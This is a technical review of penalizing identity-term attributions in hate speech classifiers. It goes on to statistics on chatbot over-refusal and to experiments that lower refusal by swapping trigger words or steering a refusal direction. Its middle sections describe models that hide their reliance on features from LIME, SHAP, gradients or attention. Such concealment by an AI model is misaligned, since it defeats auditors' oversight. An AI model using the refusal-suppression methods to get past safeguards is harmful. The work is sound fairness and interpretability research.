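SOC did not help on Stormfront. Accuracy on the articles went from 91.87% to 90.86%, a drop well within the variation between runs. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless count the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced. They describe the figures as averages over ten runs, but write that they lacked the time to run the SOC version several times, so its standard deviations may not be reliable.

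Purohit and colleagues also tried a new dataset of tweets, using 6,555 of them for training. F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with SOC and to 69.1 with occlusion, far more than in any of the original experiments. Precision with SOC rose from 49% to 81%. If identity terms had caused the false positives, deleting those terms should also have raised precision a lot, but word removal raised it only to 51%. The gain therefore probably came from some other difference in training. They did not test the Twitter models on the news articles, which might have settled the question. Their three standard deviations for SOC on Twitter are identical to those Kennedy and colleagues gave for SOC on Stormfront, possibly because of a copying error.

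*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) provides a stronger check, although it shares several authors with the original study. The researchers used RoBERTa instead of BERT, with an occlusion penalty. For comparison, they set the embeddings of the listed words to zero before training, which is similar to removing the words except that the model can relearn them. The template gap in the table is the false positive gap on 77,000 artificial sentences. In one experiment, they trained on only half of the Gab posts.

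| Training data | Method | F1 | Accuracy on articles | Template gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Ordinary RoBERTa | 49.6 ± 1.0 | 72.1 ± 7.3 | 20.0 |
| | Embeddings set to zero | 43.8 ± 0.7 | 83.2 ± 5.2 | 12.0 |
| | Occlusion penalty | 43.4 ± 1.8 | 81.2 ± 11 | 4.2 |
| Half of Gab | Ordinary RoBERTa | 37.9 ± 2.5 | 68.6 ± 20 | 21.5 |
| | Occlusion penalty | 38.1 ± 2.7 | 84.1 ± 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront | Ordinary RoBERTa | 53.7 ± 2.8 | 73.1 ± 10 | 11.5 |
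| | Embeddings set to zero | 50.0 ± 0.6 | 70.2 ± 4.4 | 8.2 |
| | Occlusion penalty | 51.5 ± 1.1 | 83.7 ± 8.0 | 3.8 |

The F1 scores are not comparable with those of the other studies, because Jin and colleagues set the threshold differently. In every comparison in the table, the penalty reduced the template gap by more than two-thirds. On the full Gab data, however, it lowered F1 by 6 points and did no better on the news articles than setting the embeddings to zero. On Stormfront, it beat that simpler method on all three measures.

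### Differences between groups

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of penalties. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on comments about race, gender or religion (6,300 to 8,000 per topic) and averaged the results over three runs. They penalized attention weights, gradients, input times gradient or occlusion, and for race they also tried integrated gradients.

The fairness measures captured gaps between groups rather than the overall number of false positives. α was also chosen separately for each measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different models. A website would have to pick one model, which might not do well on every measure.

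Penalties consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates, meaning that the models became more equal in how often they missed toxic comments about each group. For religion, the gaps in accuracy and false positives narrowed too. For gender, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably. For race, the models became less sensitive to swapping the group, but not every gap shrank. The results for integrated gradients show the pattern, in percentage points:

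| Measure, comments about race | Ordinary BERT | Penalty on absolute values (L1) | Penalty on L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Change in probability when the group is swapped | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The false negative gap fell by well over half, while the false positive gap, which was initially small, more than tripled. Accuracy fell by about 1 point or less. Identity-term penalties were meant to prevent false positives, but the clearest improvement here was in missed toxicity. The wider false positive gap does not necessarily mean more false positives, because the rate could have fallen for both groups but faster for one.

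Wang and colleagues recommend penalties based on either attention or input times gradient with the L2 norm as the most dependable across topics, models and datasets. Occlusion was the best method for detecting biased decisions in BERT, but not the best basis for a penalty.

They also tested an incomplete word list for gender, penalizing only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") but measuring fairness with 222 words for each gender. This reduced bias slightly less than the full list did, and the model kept more of its accuracy. The result is more encouraging than Attanasio and colleagues' experiment without "woman" and "women", perhaps because pronouns are common enough for the penalty to act on many comments.

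Wang and colleagues gave the chat models in the study, Llama and Qwen, different prompts but no such training, so their mitigation results apply only to BERT and RoBERTa. Newer language models do miss hate speech about some groups more often than others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. A penalty with a target of zero might help if the word "women" lowers the hate score, since it pushes both negative and positive contributions toward zero.

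### Combining the penalty with other methods

Wang and colleagues also combined penalties on input times gradient with three ways of changing the training data. The first balances the number of comments about each group, the second also balances toxic and harmless comments within each group, and the third adds copies of the comments with the groups swapped. The table shows, in percentage points, how much BERT's predicted probability changed when they swapped the group in a test comment. The results for each method alone are derived from the differences they report.

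| Topic | Penalty | No change to the data | Balanced groups | Balanced groups and labels | Swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 3.17 | 4.50 | 3.05 | 0.55 |
| | L1 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | L2 | 2.76 | 2.16 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Gender | None | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| | L1 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | L2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Swapped copies alone worked better than either penalty alone, partly because they train the model on what the measure tests. But for race, they widened the gap in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5 points and the gap in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9 points. Since penalties tend to narrow the false negative gap, the two methods may complement each other.

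Every combination did better than either of its parts alone, and those with the L1 penalty reduced the change when the group is swapped almost to zero. These near-zero results need to be checked against accuracy, because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also show no change. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy for the combinations.

### Dialect, implied meaning and later training

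A word penalty suits some biases better than others. Toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag tweets in African American English, and Jin and colleagues tried to correct this by penalizing reliance on the words its speakers use most. On a large collection of such tweets, all treated as harmless, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.6%. A dialect differs in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, so a model can recognize it without the listed words. Jin and colleagues also found the penalty ineffective against gender stereotypes in other tasks, such as predicting a person's occupation from a short biography.

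Some hateful posts imply their contempt without stating it. Kennedy and colleagues describe a Gab post that says Donald Trump was criticized for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and then adds that he was telling the truth. To recognize the contempt, a classifier has to connect that remark to the insult. The penalty reduces the classifier's reliance on group names, but it does not teach the classifier to make this connection.

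The penalty is better suited to neutral statements that name a group. Hartmann and colleagues found that "gay", "jews", "hindu", "disabled" and "homosexual" were among the words that contributed most to false positives in the commercial moderation services they tested.

Jin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the benefit survives further training. They trained RoBERTa on one forum with the penalty, then on the other forum without it. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same two forums without any penalty.

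| Order of training | Accuracy on articles, no penalty | Accuracy on articles, penalty at first | Template gap, no penalty | Template gap, penalty at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront, then Gab | 66.7 | 75.3 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 77.0 | 81.2 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

Some of the benefit remained, and F1 on the second forum did not fall. But the template gaps were still far larger than the 4.2 and 3.8 achieved by applying the penalty in the final training. The method in *Power of Explanations* (2022) also depends on the effect lasting, because it applies the penalty only in the middle stage of training.

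### How large and stable the benefit is

The three studies that used New York Times articles contain 13 comparisons between a penalized model and an ordinary one. The penalized model flagged fewer articles in all but one, Purohit and colleagues' SOC model for Stormfront. It is therefore fairly clear that the penalty reduces flagging for these word lists and articles, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. For models trained on Gab, accuracy on the articles rose by between 4 and 20 points.

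The effect on hate speech detection depends on the attribution method. The occlusion penalty lowered F1 in six of seven comparisons, by 1 to 6 points. The SOC penalty raised F1 in four of six comparisons, and both declines occurred with the stronger penalty in the original study. These results support Kennedy and colleagues' preference for SOC, but SOC lowered F1 in Attanasio and colleagues' test on English tweets about women. In that test, SOC's results also varied more over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 37% compared with 13% for EAR.

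Results from ordinary training also vary a lot. Jin and colleagues' ordinary model for half of the Gab data had a standard deviation of 20 points on the news articles. Wang and colleagues report ordinary BERT's sensitivity to swapping race as 3.17 in one table and 3.64 in another, a difference more than half as large as the improvement from penalizing integrated gradients. Small gains averaged over three runs are therefore weak evidence that a penalty helps.

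Given this variation, a simple alternative is to train an ordinary classifier ten times and keep the run that flags the fewest harmless articles. If accuracy on these articles varies roughly normally between runs, the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For Kennedy and colleagues' Gab model, that would be about 85%, still below the 90% that the stronger SOC penalty reached on average. For Stormfront, it would be about 98%, above the penalty's 95%. The penalty was therefore worth using on Gab, where ordinary BERT flagged more than a fifth of the articles, but on Stormfront, picking the best of several ordinary runs might have worked as well.

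## Checking whether the model has stopped relying on the words

Explanation regularization trains a model to have low attributions for the listed words. The main objection is that a model can achieve this either by no longer relying on the words or by relying on them in a way that the attribution does not detect. If the words help to predict the labels, as they do in skewed data, the ordinary loss favors hidden reliance. A low attribution after training therefore does not prove that the model has stopped relying on the words.

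### How an attribution can fall by itself

In the invented scorer, a group word adds 2.0 to the score. Let x be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose that training replaces the straight line 2x with a steep curve:

contribution = 2 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

The contribution is still about 0 at x = 0 and about 2.0 at x = 1, so the scorer wrongly flags the neutral sentence as before. But the curve is flat at both ends, and the gradient at x = 1 has fallen from 2.0 to 0.002, so a penalty on the gradient would be close to zero. Occlusion would still give 2.0, because it compares the contributions at x = 0 and x = 1.

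Occlusion has a different weak point, the mask. Kennedy and colleagues masked words with padding tokens, which normally only fill up short texts. If a scorer also added 2.0 for a padding token in the middle of a sentence, masking "gay" would change nothing, so occlusion and SOC would both be zero, even though replacing "gay" with any ordinary word would still lower the score by 2.0. The ordinary loss would not correct this, because real posts have no padding tokens in the middle. This is unlikely to be the main effect in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, since their penalized models also flagged fewer news articles, which contain group words but no masks.

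### Penalties that left the reliance in place

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily attention weights can mislead. They listed "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

where A is the share of attention that goes to those words. They chose tasks in which a model needs the words to do well. In one, the model had to tell whether a Wikipedia biography described a man or a woman, and the pronouns alone determined the label. In another, it had to tell surgeons from other physicians, using data in which the researchers had made gender a strong clue. In a third, they added an unrelated sentence to each film review and made the whole review impermissible.

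The table gives their results for BERT with λ = 0.1, in percent.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention to the words, no penalty | Attention to the words, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 72.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 80.8 | below 0.001 |
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 0.01 |
| Film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 59.0 | below 0.01 |

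The penalty removed almost all the attention to the words and almost none of the accuracy that depended on them.

The researchers traced how two simpler models did this. The first, an LSTM, passes information between words before it computes attention. When the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so the representations of neighbouring words must have carried the information. The second, simpler model could not pass information between words, but its embeddings for the pronouns grew much longer during training. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector. Setting this model's attention to the pronouns to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

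Three graduate students looked at highlighted words from LSTMs that distinguished surgeons from physicians. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the decisions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and none when they saw the penalized model's weights. Both models used gender, and both were about 96% accurate.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, tried a gradient penalty on tables of personal data, such as census records and credit applications. They took networks that were already trained and trained them further with the loss

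loss = ordinary loss + (α/n) Σ |∂(ordinary loss)/∂x_j|

where x_j is one sensitive feature, such as gender, race or age, and the sum runs over all n people in the training data. They then checked six attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and an approximation of SHAP, a method that shares out a prediction among the features.

All six explanation methods gave the sensitive feature much less importance after the extra training. In the census data, the number of people for whom LIME ranked gender among the five most important features fell from about 4,000 to 29. For SHAP, it fell from about 3,800 to nearly zero. The effect also held for people outside the training data.

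The networks did change, however. Accuracy on test data fell by 2 to 3 points on three of the datasets and by 4 to 6 on the fourth, and between 7% and 19% of the predictions were different. Integrated gradients also fell, and a steep curve like the one above would not explain that. The networks' reliance may therefore have been partly removed and partly hidden.

The penalized networks were more accurate than networks trained on data in which the sensitive feature was the same for everyone, so they probably still relied on the feature to some extent. Changing only the feature and counting the decisions that changed would have been a more direct test.

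On six measures of fairness, the penalty had no consistent effect. It made some networks fairer and others less fair.

Dimanov and colleagues also point out that a model can ignore a feature and still be unfair. In their example, a model decides from one number and ignores age. It approves both deserving older people and rejects the only deserving young person, so its approval rate for deserving people is 100% in the older group and 0% in the younger group. Similarly, a classifier that gives no weight to "gay" could still flag harmless comments about gay people because it reacts to other words common in those comments.

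### Deliberate and accidental concealment

Some methods of hiding reliance need someone who wants to hide it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with classifiers that decided by race or gender alone. They exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. They trained a detector to tell altered inputs from real ones and combined two classifiers:

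output = biased classifier, if the input looks real; harmless classifier, if it looks altered

One dataset described 6,172 criminal defendants. On the real records held back for testing, the combined classifier always made the same prediction as the racist one, but LIME never ranked race as the most important feature. The version built to fool SHAP was less effective. SHAP ranked another feature above race for 84% of the defendants, and the classifier's predictions matched the racist one's for 91%.

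*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a similar construction for text, which merges a model with a second one whose only purpose is to produce misleading gradients. The merged model makes similar predictions to the original, but its gradients are largest for the first word of the text or for words like "the".

Someone would have to build either of these deliberately, so they are weak evidence about a developer who adds a penalty in good faith. An auditor who distrusts a developer still has to consider them.

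The experiments with penalties are more worrying for honest developers. Pruthi and colleagues and Dimanov and colleagues wanted to conceal a model's reliance, but they each used an ordinary loss plus a penalty on an attribution, as explanation regularization does. Neither loss has a term that rewards concealment. Explanation regularization could therefore hide a model's reliance from the developer who uses it.

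The difference is how the researchers chose among the trained models. Pruthi and colleagues kept models whose accuracy stayed within 2% of the original and whose attention to the forbidden words fell most. Dimanov and colleagues set α so that the predictions stayed similar while the attributions fell. If the original model's predictions depend on a word, choosing models with similar predictions and low attributions favors those whose attributions hide that dependence. A developer who tunes a penalty by accuracy on biased validation data risks doing the same unintentionally.

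Fel and colleagues, whose penalty acts on a direction in the model's representation, found another form of accidental concealment. Their theory predicted that the model would rebuild the misleading feature in other directions, at right angles to the original. Measurements confirmed this, including in a test on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. In that test, the rebuilt part stayed smaller than the original. A check along only the original direction would miss the rebuilt part.

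### What attributions still reveal after training

Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions can still expose biased decisions in a penalized model. For the BERT classifiers they had trained with penalties, using comments about race, they again calculated the correlation between how much each decision relied on identity terms and how much it changed when they swapped the group.

How informative an attribution is after training with a penalty depends on the attribution method. Occlusion and most L2-based measures, including the L2 norm of the gradient, were about as informative as in an ordinary classifier, and sometimes more so. Attention became much less informative, especially in models trained with an attention penalty, which is consistent with what Pruthi and colleagues found. Integrated gradients also became much less informative in models trained with gradient-based penalties.

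This seems to contradict Dimanov and colleagues, whose penalty fooled all six methods. Wang and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier study looked only at the size of the attributions, not at how they relate to unfairness. Suppose three decisions change by 1, 2 and 3 points when the group is swapped, and the penalty has reduced their attributions to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who looks only at the sizes will conclude that the model ignores the group. But the attributions still correlate perfectly with the changes, so they still show which decisions to examine first.

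Both findings can therefore be true. Wang and colleagues' result may also be too optimistic, because they ran this test on models they had tuned to be insensitive to group swaps. That selection favored penalties that had really changed the model's behaviour. They did not test models tuned to keep their old predictions, where concealment is most likely.

Attributions were much less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each classifier, one trained normally and six trained with other methods of reducing bias, and four ways of prompting each chat model. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on identity terms in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then checked whether that ranking matched the ranking by sensitivity to group swaps on the test set.

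Some attributions did well in some cases, such as the L2 norm of the gradient for BERT on race and religion. None did as consistently well as swapping the groups in the validation comments and measuring the change directly. That direct measurement often takes less compute too, and for the chat models it ranked the versions perfectly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods of reducing bias change how a model works, so that attributions from two models are no longer on the same scale. An average attribution of 0.1 in one model and 0.2 in another would then be weak evidence of which is fairer. Developers who use explanation regularization will naturally want to compare the average attribution before and after adding the penalty, but those averages come from two different models.

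### Word rankings before and after the penalty

Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by average SOC score for a classifier trained on Gab posts, before and after training with the SOC penalty. They printed the top 20 words of each ranking and how many places each word had moved, so readers can work out its rank in the other list.

| Word | On the list? | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
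| jews | yes | 6 | 779 |
| islam | yes | 11 | 893 |
| homosexuality | yes | 12 | 1,380 |
| mexican | yes | 18 | 69 |
| muslim | yes | 20 | 1,875 |
| mosques | no | 4 | 264 |
| muhammad | no | 15 | 650 |
| blamed | no | 300 | 6 |
| poisoned | no | 372 | 15 |

The ranking uses the same measure that the penalty pushed towards zero, so the fall of "muslim" by 1,855 places cannot show that the classifier stopped relying on the word. The ranking is still useful for finding words on which the penalty failed. "Mexican" was on the list but remained among the 70 highest-scoring words, perhaps because it is rare in the training posts and the penalty seldom applied to it.

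The unlisted words are better evidence because the penalty did not act on them directly. If the classifier really relies less on "mosques" and "muhammad", that helps with harmless text but could also make it miss attacks on mosques.

"Blamed" and "poisoned" rose further in the ranking than the fall of the 25 listed words can explain. That fall alone could lift a word by at most 25 places, and "blamed" climbed 294. People who attack a group often blame it for something, so "blamed" may be useful context. But it is also common in ordinary news, so it could become a trigger word itself.

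Kennedy and colleagues' test on news articles is independent of the SOC scores and shows a real change in behaviour, but the articles all contain listed words. Testing the same number of articles without those words, about mosques or people blamed for something, would have shown whether the false positives had disappeared or moved to other words.

### Abuse that the penalized model misses

The opposite failure is a model that actually ignores the words and therefore misses abuse. Liu and Avci acknowledge that this can happen when an identity term is itself the insult. In "you are so gay", the other words are harmless, so a classifier that gives "gay" no weight has no basis for flagging the sentence. A SOC penalty is less restrictive, because the model could still learn that "gay" is an insult after "you are so".

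Their results don't show how often this happens, but they allow a rough estimate of how much abuse each classifier missed. Among Wikipedia comments with identity terms, the published error rates and F1 scores imply these shares:

| Method | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% |
| Penalty | 43% |
| Penalty added to a finished model | 48% |
| Word removal | 62% |

Adding the penalty to a finished model increased the misses, although training with it from the start did not. Two extra passes through the data may have been too few for the model to learn to use other evidence. Correcting a large model after training, with little extra training, could carry the same risk.

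But an average can hide the problem. If one in fifty toxic comments uses an identity term as its only insult, a classifier could miss all of them and its overall miss rate would rise by at most 2 percentage points. Catching a few more comments with swear words could offset that rise. To find the loss, someone has to collect comments whose only insult is an identity term and count the misses among them separately.

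On Stormfront, the ordinary BERT classifier in Kennedy and colleagues' study caught about 134 of the 246 hateful test sentences. The stronger SOC penalty left that number unchanged, and the occlusion penalty reduced it to about 126. One would expect occlusion to catch fewer, since it also penalizes combinations of a group word with its context, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

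### A test procedure

No single measurement can rule out both hidden reliance and missed abuse, so a developer needs several. Each should compare the penalized model with an ordinary model and with word removal, over several training runs, on text not used for training or for choosing α.

One check is to compute attributions with a method from a different family than the one used in the penalty. Occlusion is a reasonable choice if the penalty used attention or gradients, and the L2 norm of the gradient is a reasonable choice if it used occlusion or SOC. Attention is a poor choice for either. Low values are not reassuring, because Dimanov and colleagues' gradient penalty also lowered attributions that it did not target. The attributions are more useful for ranking decisions so that a person can examine those with the highest scores. If those decisions change when someone edits the identity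 term, the model still relies on it.

Swapping words tests directly whether the model still relies on them. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" shows only whether the model treats the two groups differently, so the developer should also replace the identity term with a word that names no protected group, such as by changing "Muslim neighbours" to "new neighbours". Ordinary words work better here than a mask, because a model trained with an occlusion penalty may have learned an unusual response to masks. The developer should count changed decisions as well as measure changes in probability, since a small change in probability can alter the decision when the score is near the threshold.

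Measuring false positives requires three kinds of harmless text: text with listed words, text with related words that are not on the list, and text with neither. Results on the first kind show whether the penalty worked. The second kind, with words such as "mosques", "moslems" or the name of an omitted group, is used to check whether it worked only for the list. The text should also include words whose attributions rose during training, such as "blamed".

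*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a simple statistical test that suits this purpose. It takes texts that contain a suspicious word but whose correct label contradicts it, and compares how often the model still predicts the associated label with how often it does so for texts without the word. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 400 harmless comments that contain "gay" (7.5%) and 120 of 4,000 harmless comments that don't (3%). The test statistic is

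z = (0.075 − 0.030) / √(0.034 × 0.966 × (1/400 + 1/4000)) = 4.7

Chance would produce a value above 1.64 only 5% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the word "gay" caused the difference, because comments containing it may also be angrier or use other trigger words. *UNMASK* therefore uses this comparison only to select candidates, then tests them with edited versions of the texts, much like the swaps above.

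The developer also has to count false negatives for each group separately. The hateful test texts should include attacks without slurs, identity terms used as insults, and attacks on groups that the list omits. These counts need a lot of data. With 200 hateful texts for each of two groups and a miss rate of about 30%, the difference between the groups' miss rates has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error falls to 2 points. Small samples may be why, in Wang and colleagues' comparison of models, even the gaps in error rates on validation data predicted the gaps on test data no better than chance.

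## Finding out whether a refusal was caused by a word

A penalty on trigger words can reduce false refusals only when a word causes them. A chatbot may also refuse because it misunderstands the whole request, or a separate filter may block the exchange. Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by adding, replacing and deleting words, and by changing the data used to train a model to refuse.

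### How often current models refuse safe requests

The strongest models now seldom refuse ordinary safe requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model underlying both "rarely over-refused" benign requests about sensitive topics. Anthropic also described over-refusal rates for the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as very low.

Slightly older models rarely refused benign test requests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier system card, gives refusal rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 (about one request in 430), 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The test covered sensitive topics, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

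Newer models do not always refuse fewer benign requests. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

Separate filters now block many safe requests that the model itself might have answered. Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters hand blocked requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the economically useful tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The filters on Fable 5.1 still block some benign uses. Anthropic calls these filters classifiers, so they resemble the toxicity classifiers in the earlier experiments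 more than a chatbot does.

The rates are far higher for small open models on difficult requests. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, which refused 88.6% of the requests in OR-Bench Hard-1K, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that look toxic. This figure and Anthropic's 0.23% come from different requests, so comparing them reveals little about which model is more cautious. Most of the experiments below use small open models, often on requests chosen because the models refuse them. These experiments can show how false refusals arise, but not how often users encounter them.

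### Adding one word

In an early test, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, replaced one random word in a harmless question with a placeholder named after a harmful word, such as "unethical", and defined the placeholder in the prompt. On a set of factual questions, three Llama 2 models refused none of the originals but every altered version. GPT-4 refused 10% of the altered versions. The changes kept the questions' meaning, although such an odd prompt might also confuse a model.

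Zhang and colleagues used ordinary words and newer models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. They added a word associated with harm but unrelated to the request, and generated ten answers to each version. Another language model then counted an answer as a refusal if the chatbot said it could not or would not help, even if it went on to help.

On 130 requests that all eight models had answered at least a fifth of the time, adding the word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. Adding it in the middle raised the rate by 0 to 21 points. These requests came from a dataset of harmful requests, so the additional refusals were not false refusals.

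The researchers also tested harmless requests, with Qwen3.5-4B only. They took 20 requests that the model refused less than 1% of the time and added each of ten words that, by their measurements, were especially likely to cause refusal, mostly sexual terms and slurs. The model then refused 26% to 58% of the time, depending on the word. The average refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words.

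These refusals are somewhat reasonable. In nearly 99% of them, the model treated the added word as part of the request, and a person might also wonder why someone had put "pedophilia" at the end of a harmless question. The experiment shows that one word can cause a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the meaning of the sentence. Replacing a word with a synonym is a better way to test whether it did.

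### Measuring a word's push towards refusal

To decide which word to replace, Zhang and colleagues scored how strongly each word pushes a model towards refusing. They derived the scores from the model's representation at the last two positions before the answer begins.

They combined 96 requests with 24 pairs of words, each made up of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every request p and word pair w, they computed the difference

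D(p, w) = representation with the harm word − representation with the neutral word

The subtraction removes what the request contributes by itself and the effect of adding any word at all. Because the design is crossed, meaning that every pair appears with every request, the researchers could split the difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average over all combinations, A(p) is the effect of the request, B(w) is the effect of the word pair, and I(p, w) is the effect specific to their combination.

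Real representations are long vectors, but an invented example with single numbers shows how the split works:

| | bomb − garden | illegal − compass |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Request 2 | 2 | 2 |

The overall average is μ = 3. Request 1 averages 4, so its A is 1, and "bomb" also averages 4, so its B is 1. For request 1 with "bomb", μ, A and B add up to 5, but the actual value is 6, so I is 1.

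In Qwen3.5-4B, μ, the shift that the harm words had in common, made up 30% of the squared size of the differences at one of the two positions. This was twice the 15% that came from variation between the words. Variation between the requests made up 32%, and combinations of word and request made up the remaining 23%. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also affected refusal least.

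A word's push is how far it shifts the representation in the direction of μ. The researchers tested this measure on requests and words they had not used to compute μ. The push was positive in 95% of the request-word combinations, and its correlation with the change in refusal was 0.65, even after they removed the average effect of each request and each word. In a simpler test on all eight models, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.77.

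They also changed the representation directly, to see whether the direction causes refusals or merely accompanies them. Subtracting 1.5 times μ from requests with an added harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, and adding it to the original requests raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

The shared direction explains only part of the problem. Subtracting three times μ in Qwen3.5-4B lowered refusal on the Hard-1K requests by 21.5 points, but the model still refused about two-thirds of them. Refusal of truly toxic requests also fell by 4 points.

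### A score for every word

Zhang and colleagues then measured the push of 71,583 English words by adding each one to 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and averaging the results. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while words for writing styles, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest.

The scores predicted behaviour on new requests, half of them harmless and half harmful. Words from the top 1% of the table raised refusal by 37 points, and words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 17. Across 40 test words, the correlation between score and change in refusal was 0.92. For the other models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

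People are poor at guessing which words will make a model less likely to refuse. The researchers chose 24 candidates by hand, including words that presented the request as educational, professional or fictional, and no group of them lowered the refusal rate. Adding "poetic" to harmless requests lowered it by 45 points, but also made the model answer in a poetic style.

A word's score depends heavily on the requests used to measure it. The researchers made a second table for Qwen3.5-4B using 40 harmless requests that the model almost always answered, and the scores in the two tables had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile in the first table to the 70th in the second, and "shoot" fell from the 91st to the 25th. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the second table but had no effect on refusal when the researchers tested them.

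The ten highest-scoring words in the second table included "antisemitic", a word people need to discuss prejudice. A model that reacts to it makes the same mistake as a hate speech classifier that flags articles about racism.

The tables also differ between models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, so a list made for one model would fit another imperfectly. Still, sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

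### Replacing one word

In the main test on harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues took requests that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. They chose the word by deleting each word in turn and finding which deletion most reduced the push towards refusal. This is a form of occlusion applied to a representation instead of an output.

The replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that pushed the model only slightly toward refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. This comparison matters because requests chosen for being refused will, by chance, be refused somewhat less often on another attempt.

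A second version of the test used the vocabulary table to choose both the word and its synonym. The results below are percentages of answers to harmless Hard-1K requests that most of the models refused.

| Model | Refusal before | Fall after replacing the highest-scoring word | Fall after replacing a word with little push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
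| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9 | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1 | 20.4 | 3.3 |

One word clearly matters, but it is often not decisive. Even after the replacement, Qwen3.5-27B refused 61% of the time.

These figures also overstate the effect of wording, because many of the "synonyms" changed the request. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models, but no people, judge whether each reworded request still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted only 61% of the replacements in the first version of the test and 33% in the second, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79% and 53%. Among the replacements that both models accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points in the first version and 5 to 20 in the second. Some of the original effect therefore came from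 softening the request, but a good part of it did not.

The table was more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing the synonym. Substituting a random harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and using the table to choose the synonym lowered it by only another 2 to 8. The difference between the two words' scores in the table hardly predicted how much refusal would fall in a particular request, because a fixed score per word misses much of the effect of the rest of the sentence. The shift that the researchers measured in that request was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80.

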